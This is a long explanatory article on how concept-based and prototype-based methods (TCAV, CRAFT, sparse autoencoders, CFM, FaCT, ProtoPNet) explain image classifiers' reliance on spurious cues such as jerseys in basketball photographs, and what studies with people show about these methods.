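| Search | Classes examined | Spurious cues | Classes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 160 | 93 |
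| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 630 | 357 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 322 | 233 |

People flagged the cues in all three searches, but the researchers also tested whether networks rely on them. Singla and Feizi added noise to either the core or the spurious regions of photographs and found no significant difference between the resulting drops in accuracy for four standard networks. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise on any spurious feature lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any core feature lowered it by less than 5%.

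Wang and colleagues used unaltered photographs instead. They ranked each class's photographs by how strongly the spurious cues appeared, so otters in water ranked above otters on land. They then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs of each class. All 89 networks did worse without the cues, by 10 to 30%. They also tended to struggle with the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. Since the networks differed in design but nearly all had learned from ImageNet, the researchers blame the training data more than the training method. This supports the view that networks learn cues like the jersey mainly because of the photographs they are trained on.

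Sometimes a spurious cue lowers accuracy when it is present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower on the photographs that showed the most of the car, because car bodies are also evidence for ImageNet's many car classes. A jersey could lower accuracy on basketball images in the same way, since ImageNet also has a class for jerseys and T-shirts.

Neuhaus and colleagues came closest to the jersey question by looking for real photographs that contained a cue but not the object. Networks labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some labelled bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers then built a test set with 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues. A network's score is the probability that it assigns the class a higher probability for a photograph of the object than for a photograph of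 the cue alone, so a perfect network would score 1.

ConvNeXt-L, a 2022 network, scored 0.803 when trained on the usual 1,000 classes and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. EVA-G, a much larger network with 89.8% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 0.919. More training data helps but doesn't remove the problem. The problem is less common in practice than in this test, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that had misled at least two of four networks.

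### Which concepts are enough, and which removals change the label

None of these studies shows whether a network needs the jersey, the ball, either or both. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to produce the label when all the other listed concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the label when all the others stay. Neither kind of set includes a concept that could be left out.

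Suppose three networks label the same photograph "basketball", and only the ball and the jersey can affect the label:

| The network needs | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Either the ball or the jersey | {ball}; {jersey} | {ball, jersey} |
| Both | {ball, jersey} | {ball}; {jersey} |
| Only the jersey | {jersey} | {jersey} |

Both the ball and the jersey could have a TCAV score of 1 in the first two networks, so TCAV would not distinguish them. Removing one concept at a time would also mislead an analyst about the first network, as it would with a captioned cab, but testing combinations of concepts solves this problem.

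Canizales and colleagues define concepts by words. They get a vector for each word from CLIP and use a linear formula to translate the classifier's activations into CLIP's space. There they erase concepts, translate the result back and let the rest of the classifier compute a label. In the simplest case, with a single concept vector $c$ of length 1, their own erasure method turns the activations $z$ into

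$$r = z - (z \cdot c)\,c$$

which removes whatever part of $z$ points along $c$. With more concepts, it also keeps the strengths of those that should stay.

With 200 concepts, strictly proving that two are enough to determine the label would require checking every combination of the other 198, which is impractical. The researchers instead assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the label from the original, so they only need to check the image with all 198 erased. They provide some evidence for this assumption, but it could fail in a photograph with conflicting cues. For example, restoring a volleyball net might change the label from "basketball" to "volleyball".

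They tested three kinds of network on ten classes of animals and objects and on satellite images. A single image could have hundreds of explanations, but a few explanations covered most images. For each of the four groups of images in their main results, such as correctly labelled cars, at least one erasure method needed at most five explanations to cover every image. Some explanations named something other than the labelled object, as the jersey does for basketball. "Forest" was enough for the label "deer" in some pictures, and "harbour" was enough for "ship".

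Other explanations are strange. One of the most common explanations of why CLIP mistook satellite images of a sea or lake for forest consisted of "smoke", "rat" and "duck". The vector for "rat" probably captures some other property of these images, in which case the strangeness comes from the explanation method. Canizales and colleagues similarly suspect that imperfect translation into CLIP's space may explain why one network, VGG19, had more implausible explanations than the others.

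### A jersey in a shop and a game in the park

A photograph of a jersey without a game, such as a jersey on a hanger in a shop, would show whether a particular classifier's reliance on the jersey is a fault. If the classifier labels the photograph "basketball", the jersey is a harmful cue in the sense of Neuhaus and colleagues. Ordinary test accuracy is unlikely to reveal this, because the test photographs for "basketball" should all contain a ball.

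The other is a game without jerseys, such as children playing in a park in everyday clothes. If the classifier recognises games only when the players wear jerseys, it depends too much on the jersey. If it recognises the game in the park and also labels the shop photograph "basketball", either cue is enough. An analyst would need many photographs of both kinds, since the shop or park setting could cause a single mistake.

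How much either mistake matters depends on what the classifier is for. An archive of professional games may contain neither kind of photograph, and there the jersey may help when a player's hand hides the ball. The same classifier would be a poor choice for sorting a sports shop's stock or finding pictures of children's games. But a classifier that recognises basketball less reliably when the players are white is faulty even if its overall accuracy is high, because its mistakes fall unevenly on different groups of people.

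To fix the problem with the game in the park, Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five networks, using the 100 training photographs per class with the weakest spurious cues. This cut the difference in accuracy between photographs with and without the cues to below 5%, but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3%. If the count of 48 in 50 is typical, "basketball" has only about 50 training photographs without a jersey, so someone would probably have to collect more.

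Such photographs would not necessarily fix the mistake in the shop, because they all still show a ball. Fixing it requires training the network on jerseys under a different label. Alternatively, engineers can use SpuFix, a method by Neuhaus and colleagues that splits a logit into contributions and removes the positive ones from known spurious cues. It raised the score of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on their test set from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Part of that loss came from photographs the network had classified correctly only because of the cue. In classes such as "puck", the object is often outside the cropped picture.

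## An astronaut labelled a shovel, and concepts located in the image

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) explained this mistake with a method that, like ACE, finds concepts automatically, but also shows where each one is in the picture. According to an interview with one of the researchers (Brown University, *New tool explains how AI 'sees' images*), an ordinary saliency map had highlighted a shovel-shaped area in the middle of the photograph. Someone who saw only that map might conclude that the network had mistaken the astronaut's outline for a shovel.

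CRAFT's two most influential concepts suggest a different cause. Fel and colleagues named them "dirt", which is common in ImageNet's photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when clearing snow from their driveways. The "dirt" was evidently lunar soil, and the "ski pants" were the spacesuit's trousers. The researchers think the network was probably never trained on images of an astronaut's trousers.

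No correct label was available to the network, because ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes don't include "astronaut". Thick trousers above bare ground may have been better evidence for "shovel" than for any other class. The explanation is only a hypothesis, since Fel and colleagues report no test of whether replacing the soil or the trousers in this photograph changed the label.

### Factorising crops of shovels

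CRAFT starts with photographs that the network labels "shovel", whether or not they show one, because leaving out the mistakes could hide a bias. It cuts random rectangular crops from them and enlarges each crop to the network's input size. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so these should resemble their training images more than ACE's segments on plain grey do.

CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), so a crop can contain both trousers and soil. NMF suits networks whose activations are never negative, which is true of many because they replace negative values with zero. Here is an invented example with three crops and three activations:

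$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\0&2&6\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row on the left holds the activations of one crop. NMF uses only these numbers to find the two matrices on the right. The rows of the last matrix are concept vectors, and the matrix before it gives the amount of each concept in each crop. The first crop contains two units of the first concept, the second has two units of the other, and the third has one unit of each. If the crops with the most of the first concept all show soil, an analyst might name that concept "dirt".

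Because no amount can be negative, concepts can only add to each other, which helps them resemble parts. Real activations don't factorise exactly, so CRAFT looks for the closest approximation using 25 concepts. Several sets of concepts may fit about equally well, so the result isn't guaranteed to be unique, although Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs in their tests.

To explain a new picture, CRAFT keeps the concept vectors fixed and searches only for the amount of each concept. If the astronaut photograph had activations of (6, 5, 6), it would contain three units of dirt and two of trousers, since 3 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (6, 5, 6).

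### Splitting a muddled concept

Towards the end of a network, the activations for images of the same class become more alike, because the last layer has to separate the classes with simple weighted sums. Different parts of an object can therefore blend into one concept. When an analyst can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues used this to split one concept of the class "parachute" into several narrower ones.

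They ran a test with 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who didn't to see whether this helps. Participants saw five crops from the same class and looked for the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Participants | Original concepts | Narrower concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning experts | 70.2% | 74.8% |
| Others | 61.1% | 67.0% |

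Only the improvement among the non-experts was statistically significant. In another test, about 75% of answers in both groups placed a crop with the narrower concept rather than the original one. Splitting seems to help modestly, but the analyst decides when a concept is muddled, and a concept that the network uses may look muddled to a person.

### Turning the amounts up and down

CRAFT doesn't use TCAV scores to rank its concepts. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and lets the rest of the network compute its output. After many repetitions, it calculates how much of the variation in the output depends on each concept. This measure, the total Sobol index, comes from sensitivity analysis:

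$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here *Y* is the output, and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all concepts except *i*. The numerator is the average variation in *Y* when those multipliers stay fixed and only concept *i* changes.

Suppose each unit of dirt adds 1 to the shovel logit and each unit of trousers adds 3. The astronaut's three units of dirt then contribute 3, and the two units of trousers contribute 6. The Sobol indices are 0.2 for dirt and 0.8 for trousers, because variance grows with the square of the contribution. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1.

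The index therefore measures the size of a concept's effect, which TCAV does not, but it leaves out the sign. If trousers lowered the logit by 3 per unit, their index would still be 0.8. The index also accounts for combinations of concepts. If a ball and a jersey are each enough for the classifier to predict "basketball", both get a nonzero index because CRAFT sometimes reduces them together.

On more than 100,000 ImageNet photographs, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. Fel and colleagues removed the concepts from the factorised activations, which left the pictures intact. But the test starts from CRAFT's approximation of the activations, which can lose information that matters for the label, as it did for the trains in FACE.

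As a further check, Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. For "chain saw", the random network's concepts mainly reflected colours, whereas the trained network's included the engine and the blade.

### A saliency map for each concept

An ordinary saliency map shows how the pixels affect a logit. CRAFT instead maps how the pixels affect the amount of one concept, so it can produce one map for "dirt" and another for "ski pants".

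This takes an extra step because the amounts come from a search, not a formula. The best amounts satisfy a set of equations, which roughly mean that no small permitted change would improve the fit. Differentiating those equations gives the shift in the amounts when the activations change slightly. Fel and colleagues can then trace the amounts back to the pixels with an existing method such as Grad-CAM. They can also avoid derivatives by hiding parts of the picture and recomputing the amounts.

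Combining maps with concepts lets a viewer see that the "ski pants" are part of a spacesuit, which neither the shovel-shaped area nor a list of names would reveal. But the map has the same weaknesses as the method that draws it. If Grad-CAM produces a coarse patch for a class, it will also produce one for a concept.

### Can people predict the network's mistakes?

Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's labels. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's labels and an explanation, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures without explanations. A score of 1 means participants did as well as people who had seen no explanations.

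| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

With huskies and wolves, where the task was to discover the network's bias, people given CRAFT's full explanations were right about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those without explanations. The maps accounted for part of this gain. With leaves, which are hard for non-experts to tell apart, CRAFT did only slightly better than the best saliency maps. With foxes, none of the methods did better than no explanation.

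The fox result is the most relevant to the astronaut, because Fel and colleagues chose the foxes to represent complicated mistakes. An explanation like the one about ski pants can be satisfying without helping anyone predict the next error.

Fel and colleagues recruited participants only for the three conditions that used a version of CRAFT or ACE, and each condition had between 22 and 32 participants per task. The figures for saliency maps and for no explanation therefore appear to come from the earlier study whose design they followed, so differences between the two groups of participants may account for some of the gains.

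CRAFT seems more useful for finding patterns across a class. Its concepts for "tench", a freshwater fish, include fins and tails but also the faces of white men, because many photographs show anglers holding their catch. For "soccer ball", the leading concept is players on the field, according to Brown University. This resembles ACE's result for basketball, although CRAFT's measure of importance accounts for size.

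### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT factorises each class separately, so it may find trousers once for "shovel" and again for "ski", with no link between the two. A sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary of concepts for all classes. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a longer list of concept amounts *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$z = \max(0,\ W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

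The columns of $W_d$ are the concept vectors. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

over many images. The squared difference is the reconstruction loss, which is small when the decoder rebuilds the activations well. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without it, a dictionary with more entries than there are activations could simply pass the activations through in another form. The penalty encourages the autoencoder to describe each image with few concepts. Some versions drop it and keep only a fixed number of the largest amounts.

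Sparsity doesn't guarantee that the concepts match the ones people use. Suppose a dictionary has entries for "dirt", "trousers" and the two combined. If dirt and trousers often appear in the same proportions, using the combined entry lowers the sparsity penalty, so the autoencoder may use it instead of the separate entries.

Researchers usually learn a dictionary because a single neuron (one activation) may mix unrelated concepts. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that this mixing is a natural way for a network to represent many features. Nick Cammarata disputes this for a language model in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that about 90% of the model's neurons have one main job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of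 features as autoencoder concepts.

In image classifiers, the evidence favours a dictionary of concepts over single channels. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used another vision network to measure how alike the image areas that activate a concept are, on a scale where a random concept scores 0. Single channels (each one grid in a layer) averaged 0.09, while concepts from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary averaged 0.37. The study used an unusual kind of network, so the result may not hold for standard ones.

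### CFM's dictionary of image patches

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. CLIP divides a picture into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and computes 512 numbers for each. CFM looks up concepts for each patch rather than for the whole picture, so the amounts of a concept across the grid already form a map. Its dictionary, trained on roughly two billion patches from captioned web images, has 8,192 concepts, of which an average of 12 are active in a patch.

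CLIP's patches are noisy, so CFM averages patches that belong together before looking up concepts. A small added layer, trained to imitate another network called DINO, selects which patches to average. Without this smoothing, the concepts matched labelled parts less consistently. But the smoothing also makes a concept's outline depend partly on which patches are similar in DINO, so the map may be neater than CLIP's own representation.

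The dictionary is nested like a set of Russian dolls. The smallest doll has only about 65 concepts, and each larger one adds further concepts until all 8,192 are in use. Training requires every doll to rebuild the full activations by itself:

$$\sum_j \left\| \hat{x}(z_{1:l_j}) - x \right\|^2$$

where $z_{1:l_j}$ contains only the first $l_j$ concepts. With so few concepts, the smallest doll has to capture broad categories, while later concepts can add finer detail. CFM limits the number of active concepts instead of using the penalty above. When Wittenmayer and colleagues tried a standard autoencoder with the penalty, its consistency on labelled object parts was 2.8%, compared with 15.4% for their own version.

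### Boats, sailboats and baked potatoes

The nesting doesn't show which broad concept a detail belongs to. CFM works this out from the patches in which concepts are active together. Let $a_{jp}$ be the amount of concept *j* in patch *p*. Concept *i* becomes a parent of *j* if

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\ i \text{ and } j \text{ active}} a_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\ j \text{ active}} a_{jp}} \ge 0.75$$

Suppose "sailboat" is active in four patches by amounts of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and "boat" is active in the first three. The result is (4 + 3 + 2)/10 = 9/10, so "boat" is a parent of "sailboat". The reverse doesn't hold if "boat" is also active in many patches that show other vessels.

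Comparing whole images could make "field" a parent of "cow", because cows often appear in fields. Comparing patches helps avoid this, because the two usually occupy different parts of the image. A parent can be a broader kind of thing or an object that contains the child as a part. In CFM's hierarchy, "motor car" leads to "alloy wheels" and then to "rim", and "military vehicle" has both "motor car" and "military service" as parents. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.75 by looking at the resulting hierarchies.

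The hierarchy also helps with names. CLIP represents words and images in the same space, so CFM can name a concept by finding the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction. This often fails for fine details, because their vectors contain only what the broader concepts leave out. One such vector matched "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. After CFM added the vector of its parent, "potatoes", the best match was "baked potato". In simplified form, the name of concept *j* is the word *v* that maximises

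$$\cos\Big(b_d + d_j + \sum_{i \in \text{parents}} d_i,\ T(v)\Big)$$

where $d_j$ is the concept's vector, $b_d$ is the decoder's constant and $T(v)$ is CLIP's vector for the word. CFM draws on a large vocabulary that includes nouns, verbs and adjectives.

### How well do the places and names fit?

Wittenmayer and colleagues tested the locations by comparing them with regions that people had labelled. They measured overlap, which is the area that the concept and the label share divided by the total area they cover. If the best-fitting concept is chosen separately for each picture, the average overlap is 44.3% for object parts and 44.5% for a broader set of objects and materials, ahead of two earlier methods. If the same concept has to match a label in every picture, the figures are 15.3% and 13.1%.

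Some of the drop comes from the measure, which scores a picture zero if it has only the concept or only the label. But the drop also shows how lenient the other comparison is, because with 8,192 concepts to choose from, one will often fit a dog's head in a particular photograph even if none fits dogs' heads in general.

In another study, people judged whether the concepts made sense. Of the 1,000 questions, 908 showed a CFM concept and 92 showed a random mixture as a control. Each question displayed the five pictures that activated the concept most, with the relevant regions marked, and five people were to rate the concept's consistency from 1 to 5. They rated more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent, and more than 80% of ratings were at least "somewhat consistent".

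Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded everyone who scored any control question above 3. This removes careless participants, but also people who saw a real resemblance in a random set of pictures. The control scores are therefore low partly because of the exclusion rule, and can't show how often people find meaning where there is none. Using the five pictures where a concept is most active also makes the test as easy as possible, since the concept may be less coherent where it is only weakly active.

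A language model checked the names by judging whether the top ten concepts for a photograph were in it. CFM's names were correct 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random from its own list. Two competing methods improved on their random baselines by 26.2 and 20.4 points. When people named the concepts themselves, CFM's names were closer to theirs than random names were, though this is a weak test.

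The hierarchy was harder to confirm. Another language model assessed 1,000 parent-child pairs and rated both concepts coherent in 727 of them. It identified a clear direction in 376, and its choice of parent matched CFM's in 300. Wittenmayer and colleagues report this as 79.8% accuracy, which is the share of the 376 pairs with a clear direction, but the 300 matches make up only 30% of the original pairs. People judged the hierarchy more favourably and rated most pairs mostly or fully related.

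idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), a press release, describes CFM as an explanatory layer for existing AI models. For image classification, however, Wittenmayer and colleagues train a new last layer that computes each logit from the concepts. It reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a similar layer trained directly on CLIP's activations. On Places365, a collection of scenes, CFM was slightly ahead with 55.4% against 55.1%. The concepts therefore cost little accuracy, but they explain the new classifier rather than one that somebody already uses.

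### Contributions that add up to the logit

As with HU-MCD, a logit from CFM's added layer splits into contributions from concepts. FaCT extends this idea to the layers in between. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues build on B-cos networks, whose layers have no added constants. In its basic form, with *w* scaled to length 1, one unit of such a network computes

$$f(x) = (w \cdot x)\,|\cos(w, x)|^{B-1}$$

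where *B* is a fixed number. For a given picture, the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A stack of such layers is also a weighted sum, with different weights for each picture. FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder without encoder constants and passes only the rebuilt activations on to the next layer. The concepts' contributions then add up exactly to the logit, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. In one photograph, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

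Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't show what would happen if a concept were missing. Suppose *B* is 2, *w* is (1, 0) and *x* is (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first input contributes all of it, and the second contributes 0. But removing the second input raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so an input with zero contribution was lowering the output.

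Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested removing concepts. Deleting them in order of their contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by Sobol indices or simple gradients. At one middle layer, removing only a few concepts sharply lowered accuracy. Those concepts contribute to every decision, so they explain little about why the network chose one class over another.

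FaCT's classes share concepts, so it can directly compare how each concept contributes to different classes. FaCT labelled one basketball photograph "volleyball". Concepts for the ball, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to both logits, while one other concept supported only volleyball and another only basketball.

ConEx doesn't divide up the logit. Elisha and colleagues hide the region of a concept and measure the relative drop in the probability of the class:

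$$w_k = \frac{p - p_{\text{without } k}}{p}$$

(They also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the probability of "basketball" is 0.9 and falls to 0.1 if either the ball or the jersey is missing. Each gets a weight of 0.89, so the weights add up to more than 1. If either object is enough by itself to keep the probability at 0.9, both get 0. The weights measure the effect of removing a concept, but they can't serve as shares of the label. ConEx uses them to combine its concept maps, each of which multiplies the places where the concept appears by the places that a saliency method marks as relevant.

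The studies with people also measured different things:

| Method | What the importance values describe | Main task for participants |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Shares of variation in the output, which can overlap | Predict the network's labels |
| CFM | Parts of the logit of a newly trained layer | Rate the consistency of concepts |
| FaCT | Parts of the logit of a modified network | Rate how interpretable concepts are |
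| ConEx | Drops in probability after hiding a concept | Match a highlighted region to a concept |

The 38 volunteers in the FaCT study rated its concepts as much more interpretable than single channels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that adding maps raised ratings by about half a point out of five for early-layer concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without them. Concepts chosen for their low ratings would tend to score higher with a second group of people anyway, so the maps may account for only part of the gain. A few gains were much larger, such as 2.5 points for a concept that responds to upward curves, which are hard to spot in a whole photograph.

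In the ConEx study, 58 participants did the same kind of matching task as those in the study by Grobrügge and colleagues. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD. ACE did much worse in the earlier study, so these percentages depend heavily on the pictures and participants and are best compared within one study. Unlike a rating, the matching task has a right answer, but a participant can recognise a yellow beak without learning whether the network needs it. Only the CRAFT study tested whether people could predict what a network would do.

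### Wrong names, wrong places and missing concepts

Automatic naming can give a real concept the wrong name. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic method to name the concepts in the volleyball mistake, and picked the best of three suggestions for each. This gave "balls" and "jerseys" for two of them, but "rugby" for people in shirts and "flexible" for limbs. An explanation that a network classified an image as volleyball because of "rugby" would seem absurd, although the concept behind it is sensible.

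The names people give to concepts can mislead in the same way. If Fel and colleagues had called the astronaut's concept "thick trousers" instead of "ski pants", the mistake would have sounded far more ordinary, even with the same numbers. One could test which name is better by measuring the concept on pictures of ski trousers, other padded trousers and ski jackets.

Maps can put a concept in the wrong place. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, drew maps for named concepts in a ResNet-50 and checked them against labelled regions. On average, 23% of a map's total strength fell on the right object, but only 7% on the right part. Parts are small, so a coarse map extends past their edges even when centred correctly. Still, a bright patch labelled "beak" does not show that the network responded only to the beak.

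Locating concepts is harder in vision transformers because their patches exchange information, so the activations at a wheel may depend on the rest of the car. Elisha and colleagues consider this problem unsolved and don't draw concept maps for individual pictures in these networks. CFM does draw them. Its comparison with labelled regions shows that a concept is often active in a sensible place, but doesn't establish that the pixels there caused it. A better test would be to change the pixels elsewhere and check whether the concept stays active. In other networks, ConEx's segmentation model can also outline the wrong region.

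The list of concepts may also be incomplete. CFM's dictionary captures about 73% of the variation in CLIP's patches. FaCT discards whatever its dictionary misses before the network computes a label, so its sums are complete for the modified network but not for the original. The modification lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the discarded part matters little for most labels. It could still matter for an unusual picture, such as an astronaut among photographs of people shovelling snow.

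## Prototype networks that compare birds with remembered patches

FaCT and CFM give exact contributions, but only for classifiers rebuilt around concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced ProtoPNet, which labels a bird by comparing patches of its photograph with prototypes, which are stored patches of training photographs. The explanation is a set of matched pairs, such as the bird's head beside the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow. Nobody has to name the parts or mark them in the training pictures.

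### From 49 patches to a logit

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of 128, 256 or 512 activations. Each cell represents one patch of the photograph, and a prototype is a list of the same length as a cell's. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per species, which makes 2,000 for CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

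For each prototype $p_j$, the network computes the squared distance to all 49 cells, turns the distances into similarity scores and keeps only the highest:

$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log \frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here *z* runs over the cells, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is close to 0 for a distant cell and rises steeply as the distance shrinks. Only the best match counts, so a head can match anywhere in the picture.

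The logit of species *c* is a weighted sum of the scores:

$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j$$

Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species, and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. With only three prototypes and these starting weights, an invented sparrow photograph might give the following numbers:

| Prototype | Squared distance to the nearest cell | Similarity | Weight for clay-coloured sparrow | Weight for Brewer's sparrow |
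|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a clay-coloured sparrow | 0.02 | 3.93 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Wing of a clay-coloured sparrow | 0.10 | 2.40 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Head of a Brewer's sparrow | 0.30 | 1.47 | −0.5 | 1 |

The logit for clay-coloured sparrow is 3.93 + 2.40 − 0.5 × 1.47 = 5.60. For Brewer's sparrow it is 1.47 − 0.5 × (3.93 + 2.40) = −1.70, so the network predicts clay-coloured sparrow. The two head scores, 3.93 and 1.47, are close to the 3.954 and 1.447 in Chen and colleagues' illustration.

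### How a prototype becomes a real patch

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong labels, pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. At this point a prototype is a list of numbers with no corresponding picture.

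The second stage replaces each prototype with the activations of the nearest patch from any training photograph of the same species. People can then see the patch that the network uses for comparison. Chen and colleagues proved that the replacement leaves a correct label unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning logit has a large enough lead.

The last stage adjusts only the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero. Otherwise the network might classify a bird as a Brewer's sparrow mainly because it doesn't look like something else. If the negative weights in the table reached zero, the logits would be 6.33 and 1.47.

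To display a match, the software stretches the 7-by-7 grid of similarities over the photograph and draws the smallest box that contains the highest 5% of values.

### Accuracy on CUB

Chen and colleagues trained each ProtoPNet and its ordinary counterpart on the same photographs, cropped to the bird:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
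| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding prototypes reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and raised it for the two VGG networks. Summing the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, about the same as the best specialised bird classifiers of the time, but a reader then has thirty prototypes per species to consider.

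The ProtoPNet figures may be slightly too high. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues inspected the original code for *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) and found that accuracy on the test photographs influenced training. When *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reran ProtoPNet, it reached only 70.2%, though the training conditions were not ideal.

### A comparison that the label depends on

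TCAV computes a concept vector after training, and the network never uses it. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, the similarity scores are the only input to the last layer, so if the clay-coloured head prototype contributes 3.93 to a logit, deleting it lowers the logit by exactly 3.93.

This also makes it possible to repair a network by hand. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a user study for which researchers added misleading patches to CUB's training photographs and deliberately chose a ProtoPNet that had overfitted to them. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed only an added patch, and users were supposed to find and remove these.

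However, only the last steps of the calculation are open to inspection. The convolutional layers that produce the activations are as opaque as in any other network. Like a saliency map, a matched pair of heads doesn't show which property mattered, and Wittenmayer and colleagues note that users have to work out for themselves what a prototype means. (Concept bottleneck models describe the same birds by named attributes instead.)

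### A head on the stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that matched patches explain a label only if the network and people find the same patches similar. They tested for patches that only the network finds similar and for patches that only people do.

First they looked for patches that the network scores as similar but people see as different. They added faint noise to photographs to move a prototype's best match elsewhere, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one photograph, a head prototype then matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the head had received before, though the network still labelled the bird correctly. The noise moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of 200 correctly labelled photographs for a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18, and in 93% for one based on ResNet-34.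 Adversarial training reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy dropped by about 20 points.

Such noise doesn't occur by accident, so the second experiment is more worrying in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. Compression could easily vary like this in a dataset collected from different sources, and people barely notice the difference. When the test photographs had the same compression, three ProtoPNets were 80–82% accurate. On the original test photographs, similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy dropped to 45–50%.

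The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the entire drop comes from the species whose photographs were no longer compressed. If the two groups have about the same number of photographs, accuracy on those species fell by roughly 60 to 70 percentage points.

Compression had become a cue for half the species, as the jersey may be for basketball. A viewer could spot a jersey in a prototype, but this display shows one bird's head beside another's with a high score, and the viewer has no reason to suspect that compression marks account for much of that score.

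Compressing training photographs at random, whatever the species, largely solved this problem. Accuracy on the original photographs rose to 76–78%, close to that of normally trained ProtoPNets, and the scores became less erratic. But engineers can only correct for a cue they already know about. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They are more concerned about medical images, where a bad match is harder to recognise than a bird's head matched to a stomach.

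### Pixels outside the box

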